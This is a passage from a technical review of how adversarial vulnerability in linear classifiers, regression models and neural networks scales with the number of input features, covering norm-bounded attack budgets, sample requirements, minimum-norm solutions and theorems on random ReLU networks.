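The last two columns give the average margin divided by the dual norm, M/‖w‖_q, which is the budget at which the classifier gets half of all inputs wrong. The attacked error climbs from 16% to 84% as ε rises from S/‖w‖_q below this budget to S/‖w‖_q above it. As d grows, the damage can settle between zero and its maximum only if ε stays within a few multiples of S/‖w‖_q of the 50% budget.

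When the same evidence is spread over more features, the L-infinity budget needed to change a linear classifier's decision shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of features, while the L2 budget needed stays constant. If the added features are copies of existing ones, the L-infinity budget stays constant and the L2 budget grows like √d. If they are useless and get zero weight, both budgets stay constant.

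When all features are equally strong, adding more makes the transition from low to high error sharper. The L-infinity budget that causes 50% error stays at 0.2, but the budgets that cause 16% and 84% error move closer to it, from 0.1 away with 100 features to 0.02 away with 2,500. As features are added, any fixed budget below 0.2 eventually becomes harmless, while any larger one eventually makes the classifier wrong on almost every input. To keep the error rate between these extremes, the gap between ε and 0.2 has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which means the L2 budget has to stay within a constant distance of 0.2√d.

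All of these budgets are in units of the noise in one feature, and other units can change the apparent result. Ribeiro and Schön describe a regression problem, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, with many weak features. As d grows, the prediction error goes to zero without an attack but grows without limit under a fixed L-infinity budget. In their set-up, both the evidence and the noise in each feature shrink like 1/√d. If the features are rescaled to give the noise a standard deviation of 1, every feature has the same strength for any d, as in case A, but the budget grows like √d. If the budget were fixed relative to the noise, the squared error under attack would level off at ε².

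### Adding weak features to strong ones

In Case B, each feature carries less evidence as the number of features grows. This differs slightly from adding features to an existing classifier, where the original features usually keep their strength and the new ones may be weaker.

Take the 100 features of strength 0.2 again and add 2,400 features of strength 0.05, with independent noise. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on ordinary inputs weights each feature in proportion to its strength. Its errors can be worked out from the same formula:

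| Classifier | Error without attack | Error, L-infinity budget of 0.1 | Error, L2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong features only | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 100 strong and 2,400 weak features | 0.08% | 90% | 1.5% |

The weak features make the classifier much more accurate on ordinary inputs and much more robust to the L2 attack. But the L-infinity attack now defeats it almost every time, because each new feature gives the attacker another 0.1 of movement, twice the evidence the feature contributes.

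A classifier built to withstand the L-infinity attack would ignore the weak features. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier against an L-infinity budget uses soft thresholding, which subtracts ε from the strength of each feature and gives zero weight to any feature weaker than ε. In the model with equally common classes and independent noise, the theorem that Dan and colleagues restate gives the same rule and shows that no nonlinear classifier does better. The lowest possible attacked error is Φ(−R), where R is the square root of the sum of (strength − ε)² over the features stronger than ε.

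Adding a feature with independent noise therefore can't raise the lowest possible error under a fixed L-infinity budget. The best classifier uses the feature to reduce that error if it is stronger than ε and ignores it if it is weaker. The classifier with 2,400 weak features has 90% error under attack because it uses features that help on ordinary inputs but are weaker than ε.

Two datasets can therefore be equally easy to classify without an attack but differ greatly in difficulty under one. Dan and colleagues give an example with an L-infinity budget of 6/√d. In one dataset, a single feature has strength 6 and the others are useless. In the other, all d features have strength 6/√d. Without an attack, the best classifier for either dataset makes fewer than one error in a hundred million. Under attack, the first dataset remains almost as easy when d is large, but no classifier does better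 than guessing on the second.

Nothing in ordinary training discourages the use of weak features. For their own construction, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, reaches more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs but less than 1% under attack. The proof assumes that η is at least 4/√d and that the strong feature is right at most 97.5% of the time. If the same method trains on attacked inputs, it learns to rely on the strong feature. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that, for logistic regression, such training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin before computing the loss, so a weight helps only if it raises the margins by more than this penalty lowers them.

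Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018 with linear classifiers on MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the class, while training on attacked inputs gave those pixels none. When they used ordinary training on more and more pixels, starting with the most informative, accuracy on unperturbed digits improved and robustness declined.

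### Attacks that leave the evidence intact

Some of these attacks arguably don't fool the classifier. In the averaging model, an attacker who moves every feature by 2μ toward the other class gives the input values it might have had in that class. No observer could tell the altered input from a real member of that class, so it seems unfair to count the error against the classifier.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two kinds of failure by calling an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's decision but not the true score, which determines the real probability of each class. When the true score is also linear, with weights w*, a consistent attack must satisfy w*·δ = 0, so the largest shift it can cause in the classifier's score is ε times the dual-norm distance from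 w to the nearest multiple of w*.

If the features are independent and equally strong, their average contains all the evidence about the class, so w is a multiple of w* and the distance is zero. By this stricter standard, the averaging classifier has no adversarial examples in cases A and B, even when its error under attack is 99.9%.

That protection disappears if the weights are slightly wrong. Vilucchio and colleagues consider a classifier whose weights equal the true ones plus random errors, and derive the probability that a consistent attack exists. Suppose the correlation between the classifier's weights and the true weights is 0.9. For features with a standard deviation of 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, their formula gives a probability of about 27% with 100 features, 51% with 400 and 92% with 2,500. For an L2 budget of 1 it is about 34% for any d. The critical L-infinity budget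 again shrinks like 1/√d, as in case B, although the attacks now leave the evidence untouched. (They scale their features to have a standard deviation of 1/√d, and in those units the critical L-infinity budget shrinks like 1/d.)

These figures assume the errors are spread over all the weights. Vilucchio and colleagues note that classifiers with many zero weights can behave differently, because the damage depends on the part of their weights that doesn't overlap with the true ones. If errors affect only a fixed number of weights, adding more features with zero weight doesn't help the attacker.

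## What changes when the weights are learned from limited data?

Most of the weights so far were chosen with exact knowledge of how much evidence each feature carries. A learning algorithm estimates the weights from n training examples, with some error. Useless features therefore get small weights instead of zero, and an L-infinity attacker can exploit them all at once.

### How estimation errors add up

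Suppose that 100 features have strength 0.2, as before, and that all the others are useless. A simple learner multiplies each feature's value by the label (+1 or −1) and uses the average over the training examples as the weight. Each weight then equals the feature's true strength plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The earlier formula for the error rate gives approximately these results:

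| Features (d) | Examples (n) | Error without attack | Error, L-infinity budget of 0.1 | Error, L2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 16% | 16% |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 5.8% | 94% | 28% |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 2.6% | 48% | 17% |
| 2,500 | 100,000 | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |

With 1,000 examples, the typical error in a weight is only 0.03, but 2,400 useless weights of about that size raise the L1 norm from 20 to 81. The L2 norm rises only from 2.0 to 2.5. In general, u useless features add about 0.8u/√n to the L1 norm and u/n to the square of the L2 norm. To stop these contributions from growing with u, this learner needs n to grow like u² for L-infinity attacks, but only like u for L2 attacks.

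A better learner would need far less data. With 1,000 examples, setting every weight smaller than 0.126 to zero removes nearly all the useless features and keeps about 99 of the 100 useful ones. The error under the L-infinity attack then returns to about 16%.

### How many examples robustness takes

Discarding small weights doesn't help when every feature carries a little evidence. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study such a case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each feature has an average of about 1 in size, with opposite signs in the two classes. Independent noise obscures this average, and its standard deviation σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

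In this model, one training example is enough to get at most 1% error when there is no attack. The learner uses the example multiplied by its label as the weights. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, each weight is a signal of 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. The signal still adds up over 10,000 features, so the classifier gets fewer than one in a thousand new inputs wrong. But the noise makes the L1 norm of the weights about four times as large as it would be with perfect weights. An L-infinity budget of about 0.25 therefore raises the error to 50%, whereas with perfect weights the error would stay below 50% for budgets up to almost 1. Averaging 25 examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each weight to 1 and raises the budget needed for 50% error to about 0.86.

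If σ grows like d^(1/4), making d 16 times as large doubles the noise, so the learner needs four times as many examples to average it down to the same level. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples suffice for 1% error under attack when ε is at most 1/4 but too large for one example to be enough. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected error under attack is close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

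Their proof describes an attack that works against every algorithm. The attacker takes the best estimate of the class averages that the training examples support and subtracts it from the input. If there are few examples, this estimate is small enough in every feature to fit within the budget. The altered input then contains nothing that the learner could use, although someone who knew the true averages could still classify it.

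The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data as well as on d. Schmidt and colleagues also consider features that are always +1 or −1, each slightly more likely to be +1 in one class and −1 in the other. One example is again enough without an attack, and any linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any L-infinity attack with ε below 1, so it needs only one example even under attack.

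In their experiments from 2018, a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples a neural network needed to become robust on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy without an attack levelled off with much less training data than accuracy under attack. Researchers have since tried to close this gap with additional labelled and unlabelled data.

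### More features than examples

Ribeiro and Schön analyse linear regression, where the error is the squared difference between the predicted number and the true one. If the prediction is off by e, an attack raises the squared error to (|e| + ε‖w‖_q)², where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm. Expanding the square and averaging over inputs shows that the attacked error is always between one and two times

clean error + ε²‖w‖_q².

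To find out how damage changes with d, it is therefore enough to follow the clean error and one norm of the weights.

When there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest L2 norm, and gradient descent finds it if all the weights start at zero. Suppose the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the true weights have L2 length r, and the noise in the numbers to be predicted has standard deviation s. For large n and d, the squared L2 norm of the learned weights is then about

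r²·n/d + s²/(d/n − 1).

The first term arises because n examples give information about the true weights in only n of d directions, so the learned weights keep, on average, a fraction n/d of the true weights' squared length. The second term, which comes from fitting the noise, is very large when d is only slightly above n. It shrinks as d grows because extra features give the model more ways to fit the noise with small weights. When d is far above n, the L2 norm of the learned weights falls like √(n/d).

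The L1 norm behaves differently. The learned weights point in a nearly random direction, so their L1 norm is about 0.8√d times their L2 norm, as it is for Gaussian weights. The factor √d cancels the decline in the L2 norm, so the L1 norm levels off. This table applies the formula and the factor 0.8√d to n = 100 and r = s = 1:

| Features (d) | L2 norm of the weights | L1 norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|
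| 110 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 |

Ribeiro and Schön prove the decline in the L2 norm for features whose distribution looks the same in every direction. For the L1 norm, they only conjecture that when the true weights have length r, the part of them that the examples reveal has an average L1 norm of 0.8r√n. Their simulations support the conjecture, but it can't hold exactly when d is close to n, because the examples then reveal nearly all of the true weights, whose L1 norm depends on how evenly they are spread across the features.

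In this model, once the number of features d is far above the number of examples n, adding features makes a fixed L2 budget less harmful and leaves the effect of a fixed L-infinity budget about the same. But there is little reason to add features in this model, because the clean error is often lowest when d is less than n.

### The same models in different units

Ribeiro and Schön simulate a second model, in which extra features are useful. The target depends on 20 hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy mixture of them, so every added feature provides more information about them. The researchers train on 200 examples, use the minimum-norm solution and attack with ε = 0.1. Beyond 200 features, the clean error keeps falling as features are added, and it drops well below the lowest error reached with fewer than 200.

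The attacked error depends on how they scale the inputs. They try two options, each of which holds a different measure of input size constant:

| Inputs divided by | What stays constant as d grows | Error under L2 attack | Error under L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d | typical L2 length | falls | grows in proportion to d |
| √(log d) | typical largest feature value | falls | roughly constant |

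The two rows have the same predictions and clean error and differ only in their units. In the first row, a fixed ε is equivalent to a budget that grows like √d in the original units. If the budget is instead fixed in the original units, the L1 norm and the damage both level off.

Ribeiro and Schön call the first row a mismatch because the input's L2 length stays constant while the attack is measured in L-infinity. They argue that well-known examples by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Tsipras and colleagues hide the same mismatch. For the Tsipras example, this criticism seems to fit Ribeiro and Schön's adaptation better than the original, which doesn't rescale the features and shrinks the budget as weak features are added.

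### Penalising the right norm

The minimum-norm solution keeps the L2 norm small, but L-infinity damage depends on the L1 norm. Ribeiro and Schön therefore tried other training methods on the model with 20 hidden quantities, using 100 examples and inputs divided by √d. With ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm, the L1 norm kept growing with d however strong the penalty was. Lasso penalises the L1 norm instead, and with a strong enough penalty that norm eventually fell to zero as d grew. Training on L-infinity attacks had nearly the same effect as lasso, and with either method the attacked error stopped growing.

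A model whose weights are all zero is perfectly robust but predicts nothing, so part of this protection comes from no longer making useful predictions when the budget is too large for the evidence. The two methods are similar for a mathematical reason. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that training on attacked inputs and square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso, are the two ends of a single family of methods. For classifiers, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) finds that penalising the dual norm helps most when data are scarce and perturbations are large.

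An L2 penalty can be enough to keep the minimum L-infinity distortion from collapsing as features are added, when the new features are near-copies of existing ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models* (2019), Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity trained logistic regressions to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at four image sizes, from 10 by 10 to 36 by 36 pixels. They increased the L2 penalty in proportion to the number of pixels, d, and measured each digit's distance to the decision boundary, divided by √d. This normalised distance was almost the same at all four sizes. For a linear classifier, the minimum L-infinity distortion is at least as large as the normalised distance, because ‖w‖₁ is at most √d·‖w‖₂, so it can't have collapsed as the images grew.

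The strength of the penalty mattered more than image size. The strongest penalties gave the largest distances but reduced accuracy, so choosing the penalty for accuracy alone tends to produce a fragile classifier. Distance also improved much more slowly than accuracy during training. On artificial data with two well-separated classes, the training algorithm had trouble finding the most robust boundary when d was large and the penalty weak. Once nearly every example is on the correct side, the loss is almost flat, so further training barely moves the boundary.

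Megyeri and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which uses an input whose d features all equal 1. If a classifier's weights are +1 or −1 at random, the L2 distance from the input to the boundary averages about 0.8 for any large d. The best boundary, which has equal weights, is √d away, or 28 for a picture with 784 pixels. In L-infinity, the distances are 0.8/√d for the random boundary and 1 for the best one. Training usually starts from random weights, so it has to find a very unusual boundary among many fragile ones. But a random boundary is no better than guessing, so the comparison exaggerates the fragility of a classifier that has already learned most of the pattern.

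### When more data makes things worse

The minimum-norm solution can become less robust with more examples, even though more examples usually make the weights more accurate. When d is far above n, the L1 norm of its weights grows like √n. In the model with independent features and r = s = 1, with d = 10,000 and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, increasing n from 100 to 1,000 leaves the clean error at about 2.0 but raises the attacked error from about 6 to about 24. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 2 with or without the attack. The extra examples increase the size of the weights, and therefore their L1 norm, long before there are enough examples to improve the predictions.

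*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves a related result for every method, linear or not, that fits noisy training data exactly. Such a model reproduces the noise in each training example, so an attacker can cause a large error by moving a new input onto a nearby example with unusually large noise. More data put more such examples within reach, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

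Their result holds for a fixed number of features, d, and this form of attack becomes much harder as d grows. If inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 covers a fraction (16/255)^d of it. With ten features, it would take about a trillion training examples to expect one within reach of a given input. The attack could still work on high-dimensional data that vary in only a few directions, but it doesn't explain why exact fitting would become more dangerous as independent features are added. The linear results do not depend on nearby training examples. Peng and Yang cite a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that the minimum-norm solution's attacked error can grow without limit while its clean error approaches the best possible value.

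### The budget at which attacks begin to matter

In their 2026 paper on consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues study classifiers trained on n examples with d independent features, where n and d grow in proportion. A linear rule that uses all the features determines the labels. As d grows, the damage stays between negligible and total only if the budget ε shrinks like d^(−1/q*), where q* is the exponent of the dual norm. This rate is 1/√d for L2, where q* = 2, and 1/d for L-infinity, where q* = 1.

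These rates apply to features with a standard deviation of 1/√d. To convert them to features with a standard deviation of 1, multiply both budgets by √d. The L2 budget then has a constant total length, or 1/√d per feature when spread evenly, and the L-infinity budget is also of order 1/√d. So although the original rates look very different, the attacker needs to change each feature by about 1/√d standard deviations under either norm.

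That is 0.036 standard deviations for 784 features, 0.018 for 3,072 and 0.0026 for 150,528. An L-infinity budget fixed at 0.1 standard deviations is 2.8, 5.5 and 39 times those figures, respectively, so it does more damage as the number of features grows. The damage grows at the same rate as when a fixed amount of evidence is spread over more features. This rate may not apply to data in which a few features carry most of the evidence.

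### Attacks that preserve the true label

Vilucchio and colleagues use their distinction between consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged, and other attacks to define three error rates:

- The robust error counts every input that some attack within the budget can make the classifier get wrong.
- The consistent robust error allows only consistent attacks, but still includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without one.
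- The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right until a consistent attack changes its decision.

Under L2, a consistent attack can exploit only the part of the learned weights at right angles to the true ones, which consists of estimation error. As the number of examples per feature rises, the learned weights turn towards the true ones, and the consistent robust error falls faster than the robust error. It doesn't reach zero at any fixed ratio of examples to features, because even the best possible estimate remains slightly misaligned. (If most of the true weights are zero or can take only a few values, exact recovery may be possible.)

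All three error rates fall as data are added, whereas extra data caused harm in the minimum-norm case. The results differ because Vilucchio and colleagues choose the best penalty for each amount of data, while the minimum-norm solution has no penalty to adjust.

They also study extra features in a model with hidden quantities, similar to that of Ribeiro and Schön. Over a moderate range, adding features leaves the robust error and the consistent boundary error about the same or slightly higher, while the consistent robust error falls. When features vastly outnumber examples, the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls. The lower boundary error is not an improvement, because the learned weights lose almost all alignment with the true rule. The classifier is then close to guessing, so it has fewer correct answers for an attacker to overturn.

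A small neural network trained on the same data followed the same trends. In these comparisons, however, the attacker changes the hidden quantities rather than the observed features. Adding features therefore doesn't give the attacker more values to change, whereas it would under an L-infinity budget on the inputs.

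## Why do neural networks become more sensitive as their inputs grow?

A linear classifier responds to each feature at a fixed rate, given by its weight. A neural network's response varies from input to input, so the gradient takes the place of the weights. For a small enough budget, the largest rise in a network's loss L at an input x is

rise in loss ≈ ε‖∇L(x)‖_q,

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, which is L1 for an L-infinity budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start from this estimate. If ε is fixed, the damage from an L-infinity attack grows with the number of features d only if the L1 norm of the gradient grows, so they work out how large each entry of the gradient is.

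### One neuron with many inputs

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Before training, the weights are random. If a neuron has d inputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size s, its sum has typical size s√d. Designers usually choose s close to 1/√d, which keeps the typical sum near 1 for any d. Otherwise the sums would grow or shrink from layer to layer, and deep networks would be hard to train.

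In a network with a single neuron and no ReLU, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector. If its d entries have a typical size of 1/√d, its L2 norm is 1 and its L1 norm is about 0.8√d. The table applies this to colour pictures of four sizes, with an L-infinity budget of 0.004 standard deviations of a pixel value.

| Pixels per side | Features (d) | Typical gradient entry | L2 norm | L1 norm | Largest shift in the output |
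|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 1 | 44 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.009 | 1 | 88 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.0045 | 1 | 177 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0023 | 1 | 354 | 1.4 |

The output has a typical size of 1 in every row, so the same budget changes it only slightly at 32 pixels per side but is often large enough to reverse its sign at 256. Preventing this would require the gradient entries to shrink in proportion to 1/d while the output stayed the same size.

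Under a fixed L2 budget the damage wouldn't depend on d, and under a fixed L1 budget it would fall, because the dual norm is then the size of the gradient's largest entry. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that damage grows like √d for every norm, but this is because they enlarge the L2 and L1 budgets as d grows.

### Many layers

In a deeper network, a change to one feature reaches the output along many paths through its neurons. The gradient with respect to that feature is a sum over these paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is inactive.

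To find the typical size of this sum, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compute its average square. The weights are random with mean zero, so the cross terms between different paths average to zero, leaving only the squared products. Under the usual rule for setting initial weights, a weight leading into a neuron with n inputs has an average square of 2/n. The neuron's ReLU blocks the signal half the time, so each neuron on the path contributes a factor of 1/n.

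The product of these factors is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output takes that path, where each step picks one of a neuron's n inputs with equal chance. The walk always ends at a feature, so the probabilities for all features add up to 1. If every feature has the same pattern of connections to the output, each has a probability of 1/d, and its gradient entry has a typical size of 1/√d. The network's depth and layer widths cancel out.

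The gradient of the loss is a weighted combination of the gradients of the class scores, so its entries shrink at the same rate as theirs. The weights depend on the probabilities the network assigns to the wrong classes, so the loss gradient is small wherever the network is confident and correct.

The proof assumes that

- every neuron after the input has a ReLU, which blocks half of all signals independently of the weights
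- the neurons form layers, and no path goes through the same layer twice
- each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated
- every feature has the same pattern of connections to the output.

Standard starting weights satisfy the conditions on the weights by design, and the condition on ReLUs usually holds approximately. Fully connected networks satisfy the last condition exactly. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, satisfy it except near the edges. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. It also only describes networks before training, because training changes the weights in ways that break the assumptions.

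### Average pooling

Many image networks shrink the picture in stages, sometimes by average pooling, which replaces a block of n values with their mean. Each value has a fixed weight of 1/n, so if an attacker moves every value in the block by ε, the mean moves by at most ε. A perturbation of the same size can move a sum with random weights of typical size 1/√n by about 0.8ε√n.

Average pooling is an exception to the √d rule. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that if average pooling alone reduces the d pixels to one value, the gradient entries shrink like 1/d, so their L1 norm does not grow with d.

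They tested this in 2019 by training 20 networks of each of three convolutional types on CIFAR-10. The networks with average pooling were more robust than those that skipped positions or kept only the largest value in each block, at almost the same accuracy. But they were less robust than the theorem suggests, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger.

### Enlarged pictures

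To test whether the √d rule still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first checked the loss estimate on trained CIFAR-10 networks, using PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The share of images whose predicted class the attack could change depended almost entirely on the average size of the gradient, regardless of the training method.

They then enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to the four sizes in the table above by copying pixels. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and very similar structures. After training, the L1 norm of the gradient on unseen pictures still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks for larger pictures were more vulnerable to a fixed L-infinity budget. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was the same at all four sizes.

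The task can't cause this growth, because a classifier that averages the copied pixels would be equally robust to L-infinity attacks at all four sizes, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

Adversarial training slowed the growth in vulnerability and, when strong enough, stopped it. Accuracy stayed almost the same at first, but began to fall around when the growth had nearly disappeared. Networks of equal accuracy were then about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if training had shrunk the images back to 32 pixels per side.

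Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copied pixels don't, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per side, and shrank them in steps. Vulnerability again grew with d. But this time adversarial training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than at the smaller sizes, so the extra detail helped networks trained to resist attacks. In a 2026 study of resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that ordinary networks are easier to attack at higher resolution.

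The budget in these experiments was 0.08% of the pixel range (the 0.004 standard deviations in the table), or about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. At larger budgets, an ordinary network may fail so often on small pictures that its error rate has little room to rise as d grows. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, about ten times as large. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 14% on pictures of only 32 pixels per side. An experiment at 8/255 that reported only error rates could therefore miss the effect of d entirely.

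### How far away the nearest change of class is

The gradient describes what happens very close to an input, so a small change is only sure to flip the class if the gradient also stays large along the way. A series of theorems proves that small changes can flip the class in networks with random weights that assign one of two classes according to the sign of their output. In most of these theorems, a change of L2 length about ‖x‖/√d is enough, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of features. That is 3.6% of the input's length for 784 features and 0.26% for 150,528.

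Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) give an explanation in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. If the features have a typical size of 1, the input has length √d, while the output and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. The gradient changes very little over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear over those distances. A gradient step of length about 1, which equals ‖x‖/√d, against the output's sign is therefore enough to flip that sign.

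The theorems differ mainly in which networks they cover:

- Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, cover fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The distance is ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and many small gradient steps find the change.
- Bubeck and colleagues drop the narrowing condition for two-layer networks and show that one gradient step is enough. With ReLUs, their proof needs somewhat more neurons than features, though not exponentially many.
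- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as the widths aren't extremely different. The distance is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, but their constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.
- *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) replaces the ReLU with a broad class of functions in two-layer networks. The distance, as a share of ‖x‖, goes to zero as d grows, but the proof gives an explicit rate only under an extra smoothness condition.
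- Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove the ‖x‖/√d distance for convolutional networks of fixed depth, for inputs without too many values near zero. One gradient step succeeds with at least 95% probability. They require a smooth function in place of the ReLU and limit how much the layers may widen.

Daniely and Mehalel note that even a random linear classifier typically requires a change of at least a constant times ‖x‖/√d, so no theorem of this kind could give a distance that shrinks faster with d for all such networks.

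If the typical feature size stays fixed as d grows, ‖x‖/√d is constant, so the theorems don't imply that a fixed L2 budget does more damage. They do imply that a fixed L-infinity budget does more damage if the gradient is spread over most features, because the gradient's L1 norm is then of order √d. An L-infinity change of order 1/√d therefore flips the sign of the output, which matches the √d rule.

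This pattern can fail in very deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d (as some power of it), a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. It is unknown how sensitivity changes between fixed depth and this extreme depth.

None of these theorems depends on the data. Daniely and Schacham stress that the theorems apply even when a robust classifier exists, so the vulnerability comes from the network. But a random network's output contains no evidence about the class. Training could raise the output much more than the gradient, which would move the decision boundary further from the input.

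In 2020 Daniely and Schacham also ran a small test on networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and found adversarial examples within a few units of most digits. The trained networks had clearly kept some of the sensitivity of random ones. The test used only one image size, so it doesn't show how the distance to an adversarial example changes with d.

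### Directions the data never use

One explanation is that training leaves most of this sensitivity unchanged. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane within a three-dimensional space, the part of the weights at right angles to that subspace never changes. That part has no effect on how the neuron responds to ordinary inputs, which don't vary in those directions, but an attacker can exploit it by perturbing inputs along them.

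Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels confines the data to at most 3,072 of 196,608 dimensions. The data have no component in the remaining directions, which are at least 98.4% of the total, so training a fully connected first layer leaves its random initial weights in those directions unchanged. These weights account for about 99% of the weight vector's initial length.

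Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) develop this idea in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Data Manifolds*. According to Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, the earlier paper shows that an attack in the unused directions succeeds at an L2 distance of about N(x)·√(d/g), up to constants, where N(x) is the network's output and g is the number of unused dimensions. When g is close to d, the square root is close to 1, so the L2 distance hardly depends on d. If the attack is spread evenly across all features, each has to change by only about N(x)/√d.

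Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability would vanish if training went on long enough. With the usual loss functions, the weights keep growing in the directions the data span, so the leftover starting weights eventually become negligible by comparison. They accept that real training always stops before then, but they don't think leftover weights are the main cause.

### A signal spread thinly over many features

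Their own theorem applies to networks trained to convergence. The data form several clusters, each belonging to one class, and vary within an m-dimensional subspace, where m is the intrinsic dimension. All members of a cluster also share a small random shift, with a typical size of τ in every feature. The shifts help identify the clusters, so a two-layer ReLU network learns to use them.

Haldar and colleagues prove that such a network classifies new inputs from the same clusters correctly with high probability, but that an attacker can flip the class by moving an input only in directions outside the subspace. The L-infinity size of this attack is at most of order m√(log g)/(gτ), where g = d − m is the gap between the number of features d and the intrinsic dimension m. In their set-up, τ is at most of order √(m/d). If τ is of that order, the bound falls roughly like 1/√d, apart from a logarithmic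 factor, while the L2 size levels off. An attack within the subspace doesn't become arbitrarily small under either norm.

The directions outside the subspace do carry a class signal here, in the form of the shifts. The total length of this signal stays about √m as it spreads over more features. The same thing happens in a linear classifier when a fixed amount of evidence is spread over a growing number of features, and there too the critical L-infinity budget shrinks like 1/√d.

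The theorem also requires the cluster centres to be nearly at right angles to one another, with little variation around each. Taken literally, its numerical constants seem to require an intrinsic dimension in the thousands or more, even for two clusters. Haldar and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at 13 to 38 and that of CIFAR-10 at 9 to 32, depending on the method. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to images, though it may describe the right mechanism for them.

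These estimates measure how many ways a picture can vary locally. The set of natural images is curved, so as a whole it can still extend into nearly all 3,072 dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't prove that most directions are unused in the sense of Melamed and colleagues.

### Tests of the dimension gap

Haldar and colleagues tested their account in 2024 on simulated data and images. They either looked for the attack strength at which accuracy fell or compared accuracy at equal attack strengths.

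| Data | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clusters, m = 100 | raised d | a smaller L-infinity attack was enough |
| Simulated clusters, d = 2,000 | raised m | the network became more robust |
| MNIST digits | added a grey border | smaller L-infinity and L2 attacks were enough; the L2 size levelled off |
| ImageNet dogs and churches | raised the resolution from 64 to 128 and 320 pixels per side | a fixed L-infinity budget did more damage |

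The MNIST result is similar to the one for enlarged pictures. The trained networks didn't ignore the grey border, even though it is identical in every picture. A classifier that ignored it would be exactly as robust as it was before the border was added.

In the ImageNet test, the networks reached 99% accuracy without an attack, and the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed almost the same at all three resolutions. This is consistent with the gap being the cause, but d and the gap rose together, so the test can't separate their effects. The second simulation holds d fixed, but raising m also moves the cluster centres further apart, which would by itself make the network more robust.

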